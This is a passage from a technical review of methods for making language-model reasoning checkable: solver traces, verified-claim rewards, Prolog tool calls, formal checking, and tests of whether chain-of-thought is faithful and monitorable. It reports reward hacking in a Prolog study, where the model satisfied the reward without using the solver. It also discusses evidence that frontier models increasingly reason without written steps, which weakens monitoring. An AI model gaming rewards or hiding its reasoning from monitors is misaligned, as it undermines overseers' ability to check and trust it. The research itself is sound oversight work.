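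Their published example of backtracking shows why the steps need checking. The model sets the variable x₃ to false because the first constraint requires it, judges that this violates the second constraint, and switches x₃ to true, which breaks the first. No other variable has a value yet, so if that judgment was right, the second constraint requires x₃ to be true and the problem has no solution. A DPLL solver would have stopped there, but the model continued.

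Fine-tuning on any of these traces trains the model to match their wording, whether or not a program checked them. In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) criticize prose versions of execution traces for this reason and instead reward the model for correct execution steps.

A program can write readable sentences without a language model by filling in fixed templates, as Valmeekam and colleagues did for A*, and these sentences stay checkable. No one has tested whether they would also prevent the damage to other abilities that Jung's group saw with raw traces.

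## Other routes to checkable steps: rewards, solver calls and later formalisation

Next-token training on solver traces never runs a check, so it may penalise a false statement about the problem no more than an unusual choice of word. A developer with a checker can use it more directly, by rewarding the model for steps that pass or by having a solver do the reasoning. The developer can also let the model reason in its own way, then translate the result into a form a program can check.

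### Rewarding claims that a program has verified

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with imitation and then add rewards, with chess as their main example. The model first trains on 10,000 synthetic traces, which a program generates by filling in a fixed format with the chess engine Stockfish's analysis of positions. For each of three candidate moves, the trace gives any capture, check or checkmate, the size of the advantage in pawns, the chance of winning and the likely continuation. It reports the engine's results but not its search, so the model can't learn from it how to work out the numbers. The traces are mainly meant to put every claim where a simple program can find it.

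The model is then trained on 50,000 chess puzzles with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method used in the maze study. It earns reward for a good move and for each type of claim that matches the board or the engine. A stated chance of winning gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure and none if it is more than 10 points off. If Stockfish gives 87% and the model writes 82%, the model gets about half credit. It also earns credit for consistency if it plays the move it gave the highest chance of winning.

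Training gives more weight to the claims the model gets wrong most often. The model learned to recognise checks within about 50 updates, and the weight on them fell from one seventh to the minimum of 0.05. The weight on predicted continuations, the hardest claims, rose to 0.24.

The table compares the result with stopping training after the synthetic traces, and with continuing training while rewarding the move but not the claims.

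| Model | Training | Best move found | Consistent | Captures described correctly | Average error in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Synthetic traces only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 39.9% | 31.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for the move | 53.4% | 72.1% | 21.5% | 45.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B | Reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 97.8% | 61.5% | 21.8 points |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Synthetic traces only | 21.5% | 97.8% | 46.3% | 34.6 points |
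| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for the move | 54.1% | 31.2% | 12.0% | 73.2 points |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 98.5% | 52.3% | 28.6 points |

Rewarding only the move improved play but made the stated reasons worse, much as rewarding only the plan had damaged some of the maze traces. Rewarding the claims as well prevented this without lowering accuracy. It lengthened a training step only from about 610 seconds to 630, because the researchers had run Stockfish on every position in advance.

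The last column counts a missing claim as an error of 100 points, so an average error of 73 points probably means that the model left out most of the figures, not that it got them badly wrong.

Even the best models in the table often misdescribed captures, which anyone can check against the board. The near-perfect consistency is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could pick a move first and then write the highest number next to it.

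An overseer learns little about whether a move is good from the claims that are easy to check. A short program can confirm that a move takes a pawn, but confirming an 87% chance of winning requires a strong engine, and an overseer with such an engine could use it to find the best move. Checking the claims is therefore most useful during training, or for learning how far to trust the model in positions that nobody has analysed.

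Kim and colleagues also tried using a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to assign rewards instead of the program's checks. Training took about 25% longer, and two other language models rated the resulting reasoning lower. The trained model often wrote as if thinking out loud, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini rewarded a questioning style as if it were careful reasoning.

The method also worked on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K, where a program checked each written calculation and whether the final answer matched the trace's conclusion. With a reward for the answer alone, Qwen3-0.6B solved 76.0% of problems, but only 65.8% of its calculations were right and 62.1% of its answers matched its reasoning. With rewards for both checks, it solved 76.3% of problems, 90.5% of its calculations were right and 88.9% of its answers matched its reasoning.

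Neither check tests whether the model calculated the right thing, and using the wrong quantity was a common fault in the invalid iGSM traces.

### Rewarding answers about program state

Tang and colleagues' ExecVerify rewards a model for correctly answering questions about a running program. Suppose a program sets `total` to 0 and then adds each number in the list `[3, 5]` to it. After the first addition, the model might have to give the value of `total` (3), its type (an integer) and the line that runs next. A Python interpreter supplies the answers, so nobody has to write or judge them.

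The reward is

R = 2 × [(1 − α) × O + α × W]

where O is 1 if the model predicts the program's final output correctly and 0 otherwise, W is the share of up to ten questions it answers correctly, and α is 0.5. A model that gets the output and six of ten questions right earns 1.6. One that answers all ten questions correctly but gets the output wrong earns 1.0.

Tang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for programming. They fine-tuned it on 30,000 examples of reasoning by a stronger model, keeping only those that reached the right result, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 30,000 examples. The table shows how well the models predicted a program's output, the values and types of its variables, and the order in which its lines run. The last column averages these three scores and four others.

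| Model | Output | Variables | Order of lines | Average of seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 7 billion parameters | 61.0% | 51.7% | 49.7% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then rewarded for results only | 83.5% | 67.2% | 51.4% | 76.3% |
| Fine-tuned, then also rewarded for state questions | 85.6% | 74.5% | 73.0% | 80.8% |
| Original, 32 billion parameters | 78.2% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 77.9% |

When rewarded only for results, the model became much better at predicting what a program returns but hardly any better at predicting which lines run. Adding the state questions largely fixed this. More than 90% of their effect on the average score came from the variable and line-order tests, which resemble the training questions. Some of the benefit transferred to writing code. After further training on that task, the average score was 57.1% with the state questions and 54.9% without them.

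ExecVerify rewards the model's answers and leaves the reasoning before them unchecked. An overseer can ask the trained model about an intermediate state and run the program to check the reply, but can't replay the model's reasoning line by line.

### When the proof is the answer

Formal proofs avoid the gap between answer and derivation. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, the researchers trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to prove statements from facts and rules in plain English. Each step gives its premises, the rule it applies and its conclusion. One of their problems includes the fact "Gary is nice" and these rules:

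- Anyone nice is furry.
- If Gary is nice, he is smart.
- Anyone nice and furry is cold.
- Anyone cold is quiet.

The goal is to prove that Gary is quiet. Ordinary A* follows single connections from one cell to the next, but a rule here can need several premises, so the researchers used a version of A* in which a step can combine them. A conclusion's cost is one more than the highest cost among its premises, so "furry" has a cost of 1, "cold" 2 and "quiet" 3. The shortest proof has three steps, so a trace that adds a fourth by deriving "smart" has an efficiency of 75%.

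A program grades the proof against the rules. There is no separate answer to guess, so a correct answer can't come with an invalid derivation. But the grading ignores steps that the proof doesn't need. If the model derived an unused step such as "Gary is smart" from an invented rule, the proof that he is quiet would still count. An overseer who wanted every line to be valid would have to check the unused steps too.

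Before training, both models proved almost nothing. After training on A* traces followed by reinforcement learning, the larger one reached up to 93.5% accuracy on ProofWriter, a set of artificial logic problems. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, scored 79.6% with ten worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. Every problem had a provable goal, so the models never had to recognise that a proof was impossible.

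The researchers compared several rewards, all of which gave nothing for an invalid proof. On ProofWriter, rewarding correctness alone produced the most accurate models, while rewards that also favoured short searches produced more efficient ones. Gaining efficiency therefore meant losing some accuracy, but it never required accepting invalid proofs.

The choice of traces for imitation mattered more on DeepRD, which has longer problems. The researchers tried A* with an exact estimate of the remaining distance, A* with a rough estimate, and Dijkstra's algorithm, which uses no estimate. The exact estimate makes the search efficient because computing it requires already knowing the way to the goal. Models trained on traces from the exact estimate solved relatively few problems, though efficiently, and reinforcement learning did not make up the shortfall for the smaller model. Models trained on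 Dijkstra's longer searches were the most accurate after imitation.

This fits the earlier analysis of privileged information. However, DeepRD had only 2,000 training problems, and the researchers expect that more data would help models learn from the exact estimate.

### Calling a solver, and how models avoid it

A model can also write a formal version of the problem and let a solver solve it, instead of learning to write the solver's steps. Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-3B in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*. Prolog is a programming language in which a program states facts and rules, and an engine derives what follows from them. For each GSM8K problem, the model wrote some reasoning in prose and then a Prolog program, whose output counted as the model's answer.

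In one of their examples, Louise needs 60 cakes and has baked half of them, and she will bake half of the remainder today and a third of what is left tomorrow. The model worked out in prose that 10 cakes would still be left to bake, then wrote the program `solve(C) :- C = 10.` Prolog ran it and returned 10. The solver had done no reasoning, so the successful run did not confirm any of the calculations.

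The reward for this model covered the correct answer, Prolog syntax and output format. Mellgren and colleagues also tried a fuller reward that favoured programs that were more structured and closer to a reference solution, and gave less credit to programs that merely state a number. They combined the rewards with different prompts. One asked for numbered reasoning and a fixed program layout, another required a named fact for every number in the problem, and a third told the model to review its reasoning before writing the program.

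A program counted as structurally valid if it had at least one named fact or rule besides `solve` and at least one arithmetic constraint in curly brackets. The table gives results on 375 problems. With retries, the model had up to 20 attempts and stopped at the first program that returned a number, right or wrong.

| Prompt | Training | Accuracy, one attempt | Valid structure, one attempt | Accuracy, retries | Valid structure, retries |
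|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layout | Imitation of reference programs | 21.6% | 64.3% | 65.1% | 66.1% |
| Fixed layout | Reward for answer and format | 85.3% | 1.1% | 89.9% | 1.6% |
| Fixed layout | Fuller reward | 64.3% | 66.9% | 83.7% | 89.6% |
| Named facts | Reward for answer and format | 34.4% | 49.6% | 66.9% | 94.7% |
| Self-review | Reward for answer and format | 74.4% | 0.8% | 88.5% | 1.3% |
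| Self-review | Fuller reward | 72.0% | 76.3% | 87.7% | 91.5% |

Mellgren and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between accuracy and auditability. When the reward doesn't cover structure, the model can earn it most easily by reasoning in prose, which it already does well, and using Prolog only to print the result. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model satisfies the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

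The last two rows suggest that the trade-off can be small. With self-review and retries, the fuller reward raised structural validity from 1.3% to 91.5% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, or three problems out of 375. Accuracy fell much more with the other prompts. Requiring a named fact for every number led to more complicated programs, many of which ran but gave the wrong answer.

Structural validity is also a rough measure of whether Prolog did the calculation. The program `solve(X) :- {X = 60/2/2*2/3}.` contains the whole cake calculation but fails the test because it has no other named fact or rule. A program that just sets X to 10 in curly brackets would pass if it also included the fact `cakes(60).` So the 1.6% may understate how often the program contained the calculation, and the 91.5% may overstate it.

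When the program contains the calculation, calling a solver has an advantage over writing out the solver's steps. The answer is guaranteed to come from the program, so an overseer doesn't have to ask whether the model ignored the program and got the answer some other way.

### The translation becomes the unchecked step

A solver reasons from the formal statement it receives, even if that statement misrepresents the problem. Suppose a rulebook states that only members may vote, and Ana is a member. The correct translation is "if someone may vote, they are a member". A model might write "if someone is a member, they may vote" instead, and the solver would then prove that Ana may vote. Each step of the proof would be valid, but the conclusion wouldn't follow from the rulebook.

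*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compares models that translate problems for a solver with models that write out their own reasoning. The study tested four strong models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one attempt per problem. On three standard sets of logic problems, adding a solver changed each model's average accuracy by less than one percentage point, because both methods scored between 96% and 100%.

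The solver helped more on harder synthetic problems. It was about as accurate as written reasoning on proofs of up to five steps, but led by about 5 points at 6 to 9 steps, 8 at 10 to 13 and 14 at 14 to 17. With the solver, accuracy on the longest proofs was 76.7% of accuracy on the shortest, compared with 62.2% for written reasoning.

A solver's deductions don't become less reliable as proofs get longer, and Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to translation. Longer problems give a model more chances to name things inconsistently. If it writes `member(ana)` in one line and `is_member(ana)` in another, the solver treats them as unrelated and may fail to find the proof. A program can flag some of these inconsistencies by listing names that appear only once, but it can't detect when the model translates an "only" statement with the implication reversed.

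The comparison may be slightly uneven. The translating models saw three worked examples, while the others saw none. Wang and colleagues also discarded synthetic problems on which a language model's answer disagreed with the solver's. This removed faulty problems, but it may also have removed some that were hard to solve by written reasoning, which would make the solver's lead look smaller than it is.

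Smaller models more often write malformed logic, which a solver rejects. Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters mostly produced usable translations, while those with 1 to 4 billion often did not. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 models almost never produced usable translations, because they tried to solve the problems in prose even when told to translate them. Mellgren's model had learned a similar habit from its reward.

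An overseer who relies on a solver has to compare each fact and rule in the problem with its translation. This takes less work than checking a long search, since the solver guarantees everything after the translation. But the 20% of Wang's synthetic problems with the most facts had 45 to 107 each, which is a lot to compare by eye.

### Formalising reasoning after the model writes it

The remaining route does not change how the model reasons. *VeryTrace*, by Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), converts ordinary reasoning into a small formal language and then checks it. A language model first lists the problem's facts, assumptions and constraints without seeing the reasoning. A second call to the model translates the reasoning into steps, each of which is a computation, assumption, deduction or conclusion.

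Suppose a robot starts at (1,2), facing east, and must not enter (3,2). If the robot moves forward two cells in the reasoning, the translation contains the calculation x = 1 + 2 and the constraint "position is not (3,2)". A program evaluates both and reports the step at which the constraint fails. It can also confirm that each step refers only to facts, assumptions and earlier steps. But if the reasoning includes "the door is locked, so the robot must go round", the program can't check whether the conclusion follows, and a language model has to judge it.

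The judge checks every deduction and assumption, any constraint that can't run as code, and the link from the steps to the final answer. When the check finds an error, the original model gets a description of it and tries again, up to five times.

Extracting the constraints separately is a safeguard, because a translator that has already read the reasoning may leave out a constraint that the reasoning breaks, making the trace look valid. The evidence that this helps is limited. Separate extraction raised accuracy on small planning problems from 88.4% to 94.7%, but the difference on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was only one problem out of 30, and accuracy on questions about family relationships was slightly lower.

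The table gives answer accuracy with and without the full system. In every case, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking did the translating and judging.

| Model that reasons | Mathematics | Robot planning | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.3% → 26.7% | 8.7% → 36.3% | 36.7% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 83.3% → 90.0% | 60.3% → 89.3% | 36.0% → 70.0% |

Llama's gains may have come from a stronger model's feedback rather than from the formal checks. Qwen had no such help, and its large gain in planning suggests that explicit positions and constraints are useful. On family relationships, where there is little to calculate, a simpler method in which the model questions its own draft did just as well, at 70.3%. After all the repairs, Qwen's answers were still wrong on 10% of the mathematics problems, 11% of the plans and 30% of the family questions. These error rates don't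 measure how often the system accepts a bad step or rejects a good one.

*LogicTrack*, by Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), checks each step before the model writes the next. A step consists of the known facts it uses, any background assumptions, and a conclusion. A language model translates these into logic, and a solver checks whether the facts, the assumptions and the negation of the conclusion contradict one another. If they do, the conclusion follows. If the step scores too low, the model receives feedback and rewrites it.

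Any conclusion would pass this test if the premises contradicted each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. LogicTrack therefore also checks that the facts and assumptions are consistent. Logic alone can't show whether the background assumptions are true, so LogicTrack uses a language model to judge that.

Hu and colleagues report the share of steps that fail verification. The table gives examples from ProofWriter, FOLIO (more natural logic problems) and LogiQA (exam-style questions).

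| Model | Problems | Unverified steps | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | ProofWriter | 37.5% → 23.8% | 54.3% → 79.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | LogiQA | 46.3% → 16.1% | 61.9% → 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | FOLIO | 75.6% → 27.8% | 79.3% → 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | LogiQA | 63.1% → 68.6% | 62.5% → 65.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | ProofWriter | 24.6% → 21.5% | 100% → 99.5% |

An unverified step may still be correct. GPT-5-nano answered every ProofWriter problem correctly without LogicTrack, although a quarter of its steps failed the check. Many of those steps were probably sound but hard to translate. A higher share of verified steps also doesn't always lead to better answers, as GPT-4o-mini's results on LogiQA show. LogicTrack selects steps using the same kind of check later used to evaluate them, so part of the improvement may come from wording that is easier to translate.

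Across all eight problem sets, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. The share of problems with both a right answer and a fully verified trace appears to have risen from 21.5% to 46.6%. If so, about two in five right answers still had at least one unverified step.

Hu and colleagues also turned about 6,000 of these corrected runs into training data. Each example keeps the rejected step, adds a backtracking marker and continues with a version that passed. This comes closer to DAgger than most training on solver traces does, because the solver identifies errors in a model's own reasoning, although the model still has to supply the correction.

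The table sets these routes beside imitation of solver traces.

| Route | What is checked, and by what | Effect on accuracy | Where an unchecked step remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solver traces | Every written step, by a validator | Large gains on some puzzles; raw traces can harm other abilities | The formal statement, if the problem began as prose |
| Rewarding valid steps | Selected claims or a whole proof, by rules, an interpreter or an engine | No loss in chess or school arithmetic | Claims outside the reward and the prose around them |
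| Calling a solver | Everything derived from the formal statement, by the solver | From almost no loss to more than 20 points in the Prolog study; gains on long deductions | The translation, and any reasoning done in prose first |
| Formalising afterwards | Calculations and logical steps, by a program or solver | Mostly gains, with some losses | The translation, and whatever a language model judges |

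## Whether the written steps are the ones the model uses

An overseer can treat a trace as a proof of the answer or as a record of how the model reached it. A proof only has to be valid, however the model found the answer, while a record also has to be faithful, meaning that the answer depends on the written steps. The overseer needs a record when no validator can determine whether the answer is right, or when predicting how the model will behave on problems that nobody has checked.

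A trace's validity is weak evidence of its faithfulness because a network also keeps intermediate results in its activations, the numbers passed between its layers, which a validator doesn't check. The network could solve the maze there and use that solution to write both a correct trace and a correct plan. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates faithfulness from legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the answer needed). A valid solver trace can be legible and complete without influencing the answer.

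An invalid trace is just as ambiguous, because a network can compute the right quantity and write the wrong symbol for it. One of the scrambled arithmetic traces failed every check but still carried correct values into its readable steps. Puduppully and colleagues say that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful internal reasoning, and that they did not measure faithfulness.

### Editing, cutting and probing

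The most direct test is to change one line of a trace and let the model continue. In the small walled grid, line 5 puts (1,1) on the open list with a cost of 2. Suppose a researcher changes that cost to 5.

| Line | A* prints | If later lines use the edited cost | If they ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | `create 1 1 c2 c2` | `create 1 1 c5 c2` (edited) | `create 1 1 c5 c2` (edited) |
| 6 | `close 1 1 c2 c2` | `close 1 1 c5 c2` | `close 1 1 c2 c2` |
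| 7 | `create 2 1 c3 c1` | `create 2 1 c6 c1` | `create 2 1 c3 c1` |
| 8 | `close 2 1 c3 c1` | `close 2 1 c6 c1` | `close 2 1 c3 c1` |
| 9 | `create 2 0 c4 c0` | `create 2 0 c7 c0` | `create 2 0 c4 c0` |
| 10 | `close 2 0 c4 c0` | `close 2 0 c7 c0` | `close 2 0 c4 c0` |

If the edit doesn't change the later steps, the model must be getting the costs from the maze or from earlier lines. This grid has only one route, so the plan should be the same either way, and the edit tests only the later steps.

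To test whether the model uses its written steps, a researcher can edit a trace so that it leads to a different plan. In the open 2-by-2 grid, A* can reach (1,1) through either (1,0) or (0,1). The researcher replaces `close 1 0 c1 c1` with `close 0 1 c1 c1` in a finished trace and has the model write the plan. If the plan now goes through (0,1), it depends on that line. If it still goes through (1,0), the model chose the route some other way.

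Both versions of that trace are legal, which makes the result easier to interpret. Writing `create 1 0 c1 c1` into the walled grid would contradict the maze, and a model that ignored such a line might still rely on its trace in normal use.

To test how much of the trace a model needs, a researcher can cut the trace off after a quarter or half of its lines, make the model write the plan immediately, and compare its accuracy with that of the full trace. The closest experiment described earlier is the one in which Dualformer skipped its trace. It still solved most large mazes, but it may have used a trace whenever it wrote one. Its training had also included plans without traces. For a model without such training, a drop in accuracy might only reflect the unfamiliar format.

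A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact from the network's activations, such as whether (2,1) is on the final route. If it can do so before the model has written line 1, the network worked out at least part of the route before starting the written search. But a probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the plan changes. A powerful probe might also solve the maze itself, so it helps to run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

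Ye and colleagues used probes on the internal states of networks trained on iGSM, the synthetic arithmetic problems, and took the results as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues asked what an observer could infer from the text alone, so both studies can be right about the same network.

The errors in the arithmetic traces suggest indirectly that the answers usually followed from the written values. If the network had been getting its answers independently of the text, many answers should have been right despite written errors that would have made them wrong. Of the 377 right answers that followed a step with the wrong inputs, only 20 had a wrong value that reached the answer. In the rest, the error was harmless. The maze models look less consistent, since the one trained on Wilson mazes sometimes wrote a legal trace and then a plan that didn't match it.

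In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) changes the question instead of the trace. A program turns the trace's equations into a formula, replaces one number from the question, and calculates the answer the same method would now give. The model then answers the changed question, and the program compares the two answers.

One question is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. LLaMA-2-7B-chat wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82, although the right answer is 18. When the price was raised to $5, the model answered 450. The method in its first trace would have given 205, so the model didn't use that method to get 450.

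Hegde ran this test on 847 school arithmetic problems. When the model's second answer matched the prediction, the original answer was correct 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% over all the problems. But the test also rejected 45.5% of the correct traces. The model may have used a different method on the changed question or made a mistake applying the same one, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. LLaMA-2 is weak by current standards, so these rates may not hold for newer models.

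### The case against reading traces as reasoning

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that users and researchers should not assume a trace has a meaning they can rely on. They accept that traces raise accuracy and that some passages make sense to readers, but argue that those passages may make sense only because the model was trained on human text. The paper comes from the group behind the maze and question-answering studies and appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

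They propose thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, some extra text A makes a correct solution more likely:

P(model solves T given T + A) > P(model solves T given T alone)

Training teaches the model to produce such an A for each task. Nothing in the inequality requires A to be readable or true.

Part of the evidence offered is that models trained on swapped traces solve mazes well. But changing the training data produces a different network. Training encourages a network to use the steps it writes only when the training traces are correct, so the result doesn't show that a network trained on correct traces solves mazes without using its own.

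In another test, whose result is harder to dismiss, they gave a model trained on complex mazes some grids with the start and goal in open space. A* needs very little work on these grids, but the model often wrote extremely long traces, in many cases until it ran out of room. These traces only imitated A*'s notation.

They also cite their own study, in which seeing a trace, or a summary of one, made people who could not check the answers themselves more likely to accept wrong ones. This is a good argument against showing users free-form reasoning as a reason for trust. It has less force against solver traces, because a validator's result doesn't depend on how convincing a line sounds.

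They advise verifying the solution rather than the trace. That works for a maze route, but not for an answer of "unsatisfiable" or a claim that no shorter route exists. Those need a proof, such as a valid solver trace.

### The case that long calculations must be written down

The opposing argument starts from the transformer's design. Within one prediction, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes a token and reads it in the next prediction. A calculation with more dependent steps than one pass can perform therefore has to go through the text.

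Kambhampati and colleagues rely on the same fact when they dismiss the "aha" in R1's traces, since the input to the next prediction differs only by one added token. So the two sides largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether a token means the same thing to the network as it does to a reader.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns the argument into a measurement. It describes a network as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them or taking the smaller, or applies a function to one number. Operations that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third. The depth of the circuit is the number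 of operations in its longest chain, where each operation uses the result of the one before it.

A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, counting only circuits whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, a huge lookup table would count as a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so the researchers calculate the depth of a circuit that computes the function, which gives an upper bound.

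They then mark the points that a person can read, such as the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations between marked points. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, it is at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length of 131,072. Doubling the text adds only 20. Writing 1,000 tokens, by contrast, allows about 1,000 passes in sequence, or chains of up to 11.5 million operations.

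These bounds are too high to show that a maze model needs its trace. A 30-by-30 maze has 900 cells. Suppose a circuit stores the shortest known distance between every pair of cells and updates each distance by trying every cell as a midpoint. Each update takes one addition and ten rounds of taking the smaller of two numbers, for a depth of 11. Each repetition doubles the length of the routes covered, so ten repetitions find every shortest distance at a total depth of 110. Depth therefore doesn't rule out computing the distances without a trace, though the circuit would need billions of parallel operations, which may be too many for a small network.

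The arithmetic problems are even shallower, with 15 dependent operations against a bound of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model. Yet the network trained without traces solved only a quarter of the 15-operation problems. It needed written steps because it had not learned to solve the problems reliably without them, and better training could remove that need without changing the network's design.

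The result also depends on which points count as readable. A model trained on swapped traces writes legible A* notation unrelated to its maze, and a calculation that marks every written token as readable would count that notation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether someone can answer questions about the computation from the marked text, a test that swapped traces would fail. They acknowledge that deciding what is readable takes judgement.

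That judgement matters a great deal for DiffusionGemma, which writes a block of text at once and revises it over as many as 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that its opaque serial depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the intermediate drafts are readable, and roughly 48 times if they aren't. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) offers a version of the measure that developers could determine before training, from the model's design, training recipe and planned use.

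Some designs would weaken the argument for any kind of trace. If a model passes its activations from one step to the next without turning them into words, 1,000 steps allow about 1,000 times the opaque depth of one step. A memory that stores activations between conversations removes the bound.

### What frontier models do without writing

Recent tests suggest that large models can do more and more without written steps. AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

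According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without written working OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. Human time is a rough guide to difficulty, but it doesn't measure serial depth, because a student may spend most of those 40 minutes on attempts that a network could make in parallel.

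Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured the same ability across many kinds of task. They estimated how long people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing without written reasoning. That time has doubled roughly every year.

The cause seems to lie partly in pretraining. OpenAI linked better unwritten reasoning to lower base-model perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can improve a different ability, which is controlling what the written reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor.

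draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity, and cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model runs its layers several times before it writes a token, and each extra loop adds roughly another pass of opaque depth. If the report is right, Astra's jump in unwritten mathematics may owe something to its design as well as its training.

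An earlier study, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, gives some reason to keep reading traces. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. These results are compatible with the newer ones, because a model that can work without writing can still reveal a great deal when it does write.

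The trend matters for solver traces because a trace constrains the answer only to the extent that the model needs it to solve the problem. If the model can't solve the problem internally, it has to get the answer from the trace, so an error there tends to make the answer wrong. But a model that can solve it internally can give the same plan after writing a correct A* run, an incorrect one or a run for a different maze.

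Training might strengthen the connection between the written steps and the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that a model's final answer came to depend more on its reasoning when the model was rewarded for reasoning that is informative about its output. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that rewarding the written steps directly could make them a less faithful account of how the model decides. That concern applies to the rewards for valid steps described in the previous section.

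### Computing the answer from the trace

A developer can make the answer depend on the trace by taking the last step away from the model. In the maze task, this would work as follows:

1. The model reads the maze and writes only a trace.
2. A validator replays the trace and rejects it if any step breaks a rule or the goal is never closed.
3. A program follows the stored parents back from the goal and outputs the route.
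4. The system discards any plan the model writes.

The trace then resembles a call to an outside tool. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt such calls from their objection because something other than the model has to be able to read them. The plan can no longer differ from the trace, and researchers can tell whether the answer depends on the trace without editing, cutting or probing anything.

The drawback is that a broken trace gives no answer. Over the five types of maze, about half of the Wilson model's outputs would yield a legal route and the rest nothing. The model that reinforcement learning had raised to 89.1% accuracy could fall as low as 38.7%, because its other right answers came with invalid traces. However, if the developer based the reward on the route computed from the trace, a broken trace would receive no reward, and training would no longer favour models that produce invalid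 traces.

The design can't ensure that a trace is correct. The trace about the ducks is wrong, even though each of its equations is true and running it as a program returns $82, as written. Hegde found no false equation in 67% of the wrong traces, so checking the arithmetic would miss most of these failures. Catching them still requires a formal description of the problem.

The program also can't show why the model wrote the steps it did. A model might choose a route internally and then write a search that leads to it. In the grid without its wall, a lenient validator would let the program return the four-move route instead of the two-move one. A strict validator with a fixed rule for ties accepts only one trace per maze, so a trace written to reach a different route would fail. But an overseer who can run that check can also solve the maze with A*, without the model.

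The design is more useful when a validator can give the model choices without risking a wrong answer. In DPLL, a procedure for satisfiability problems, the model can pick any variable to try next. A good choice may save thousands of steps, and the reasoning behind it may not appear in the text. If the validator confirms that every branch ends in a contradiction, the formula is unsatisfiable however the model chose its variables. Hidden reasoning can affect the proof's length and whether the model finishes it, but not the verdict.
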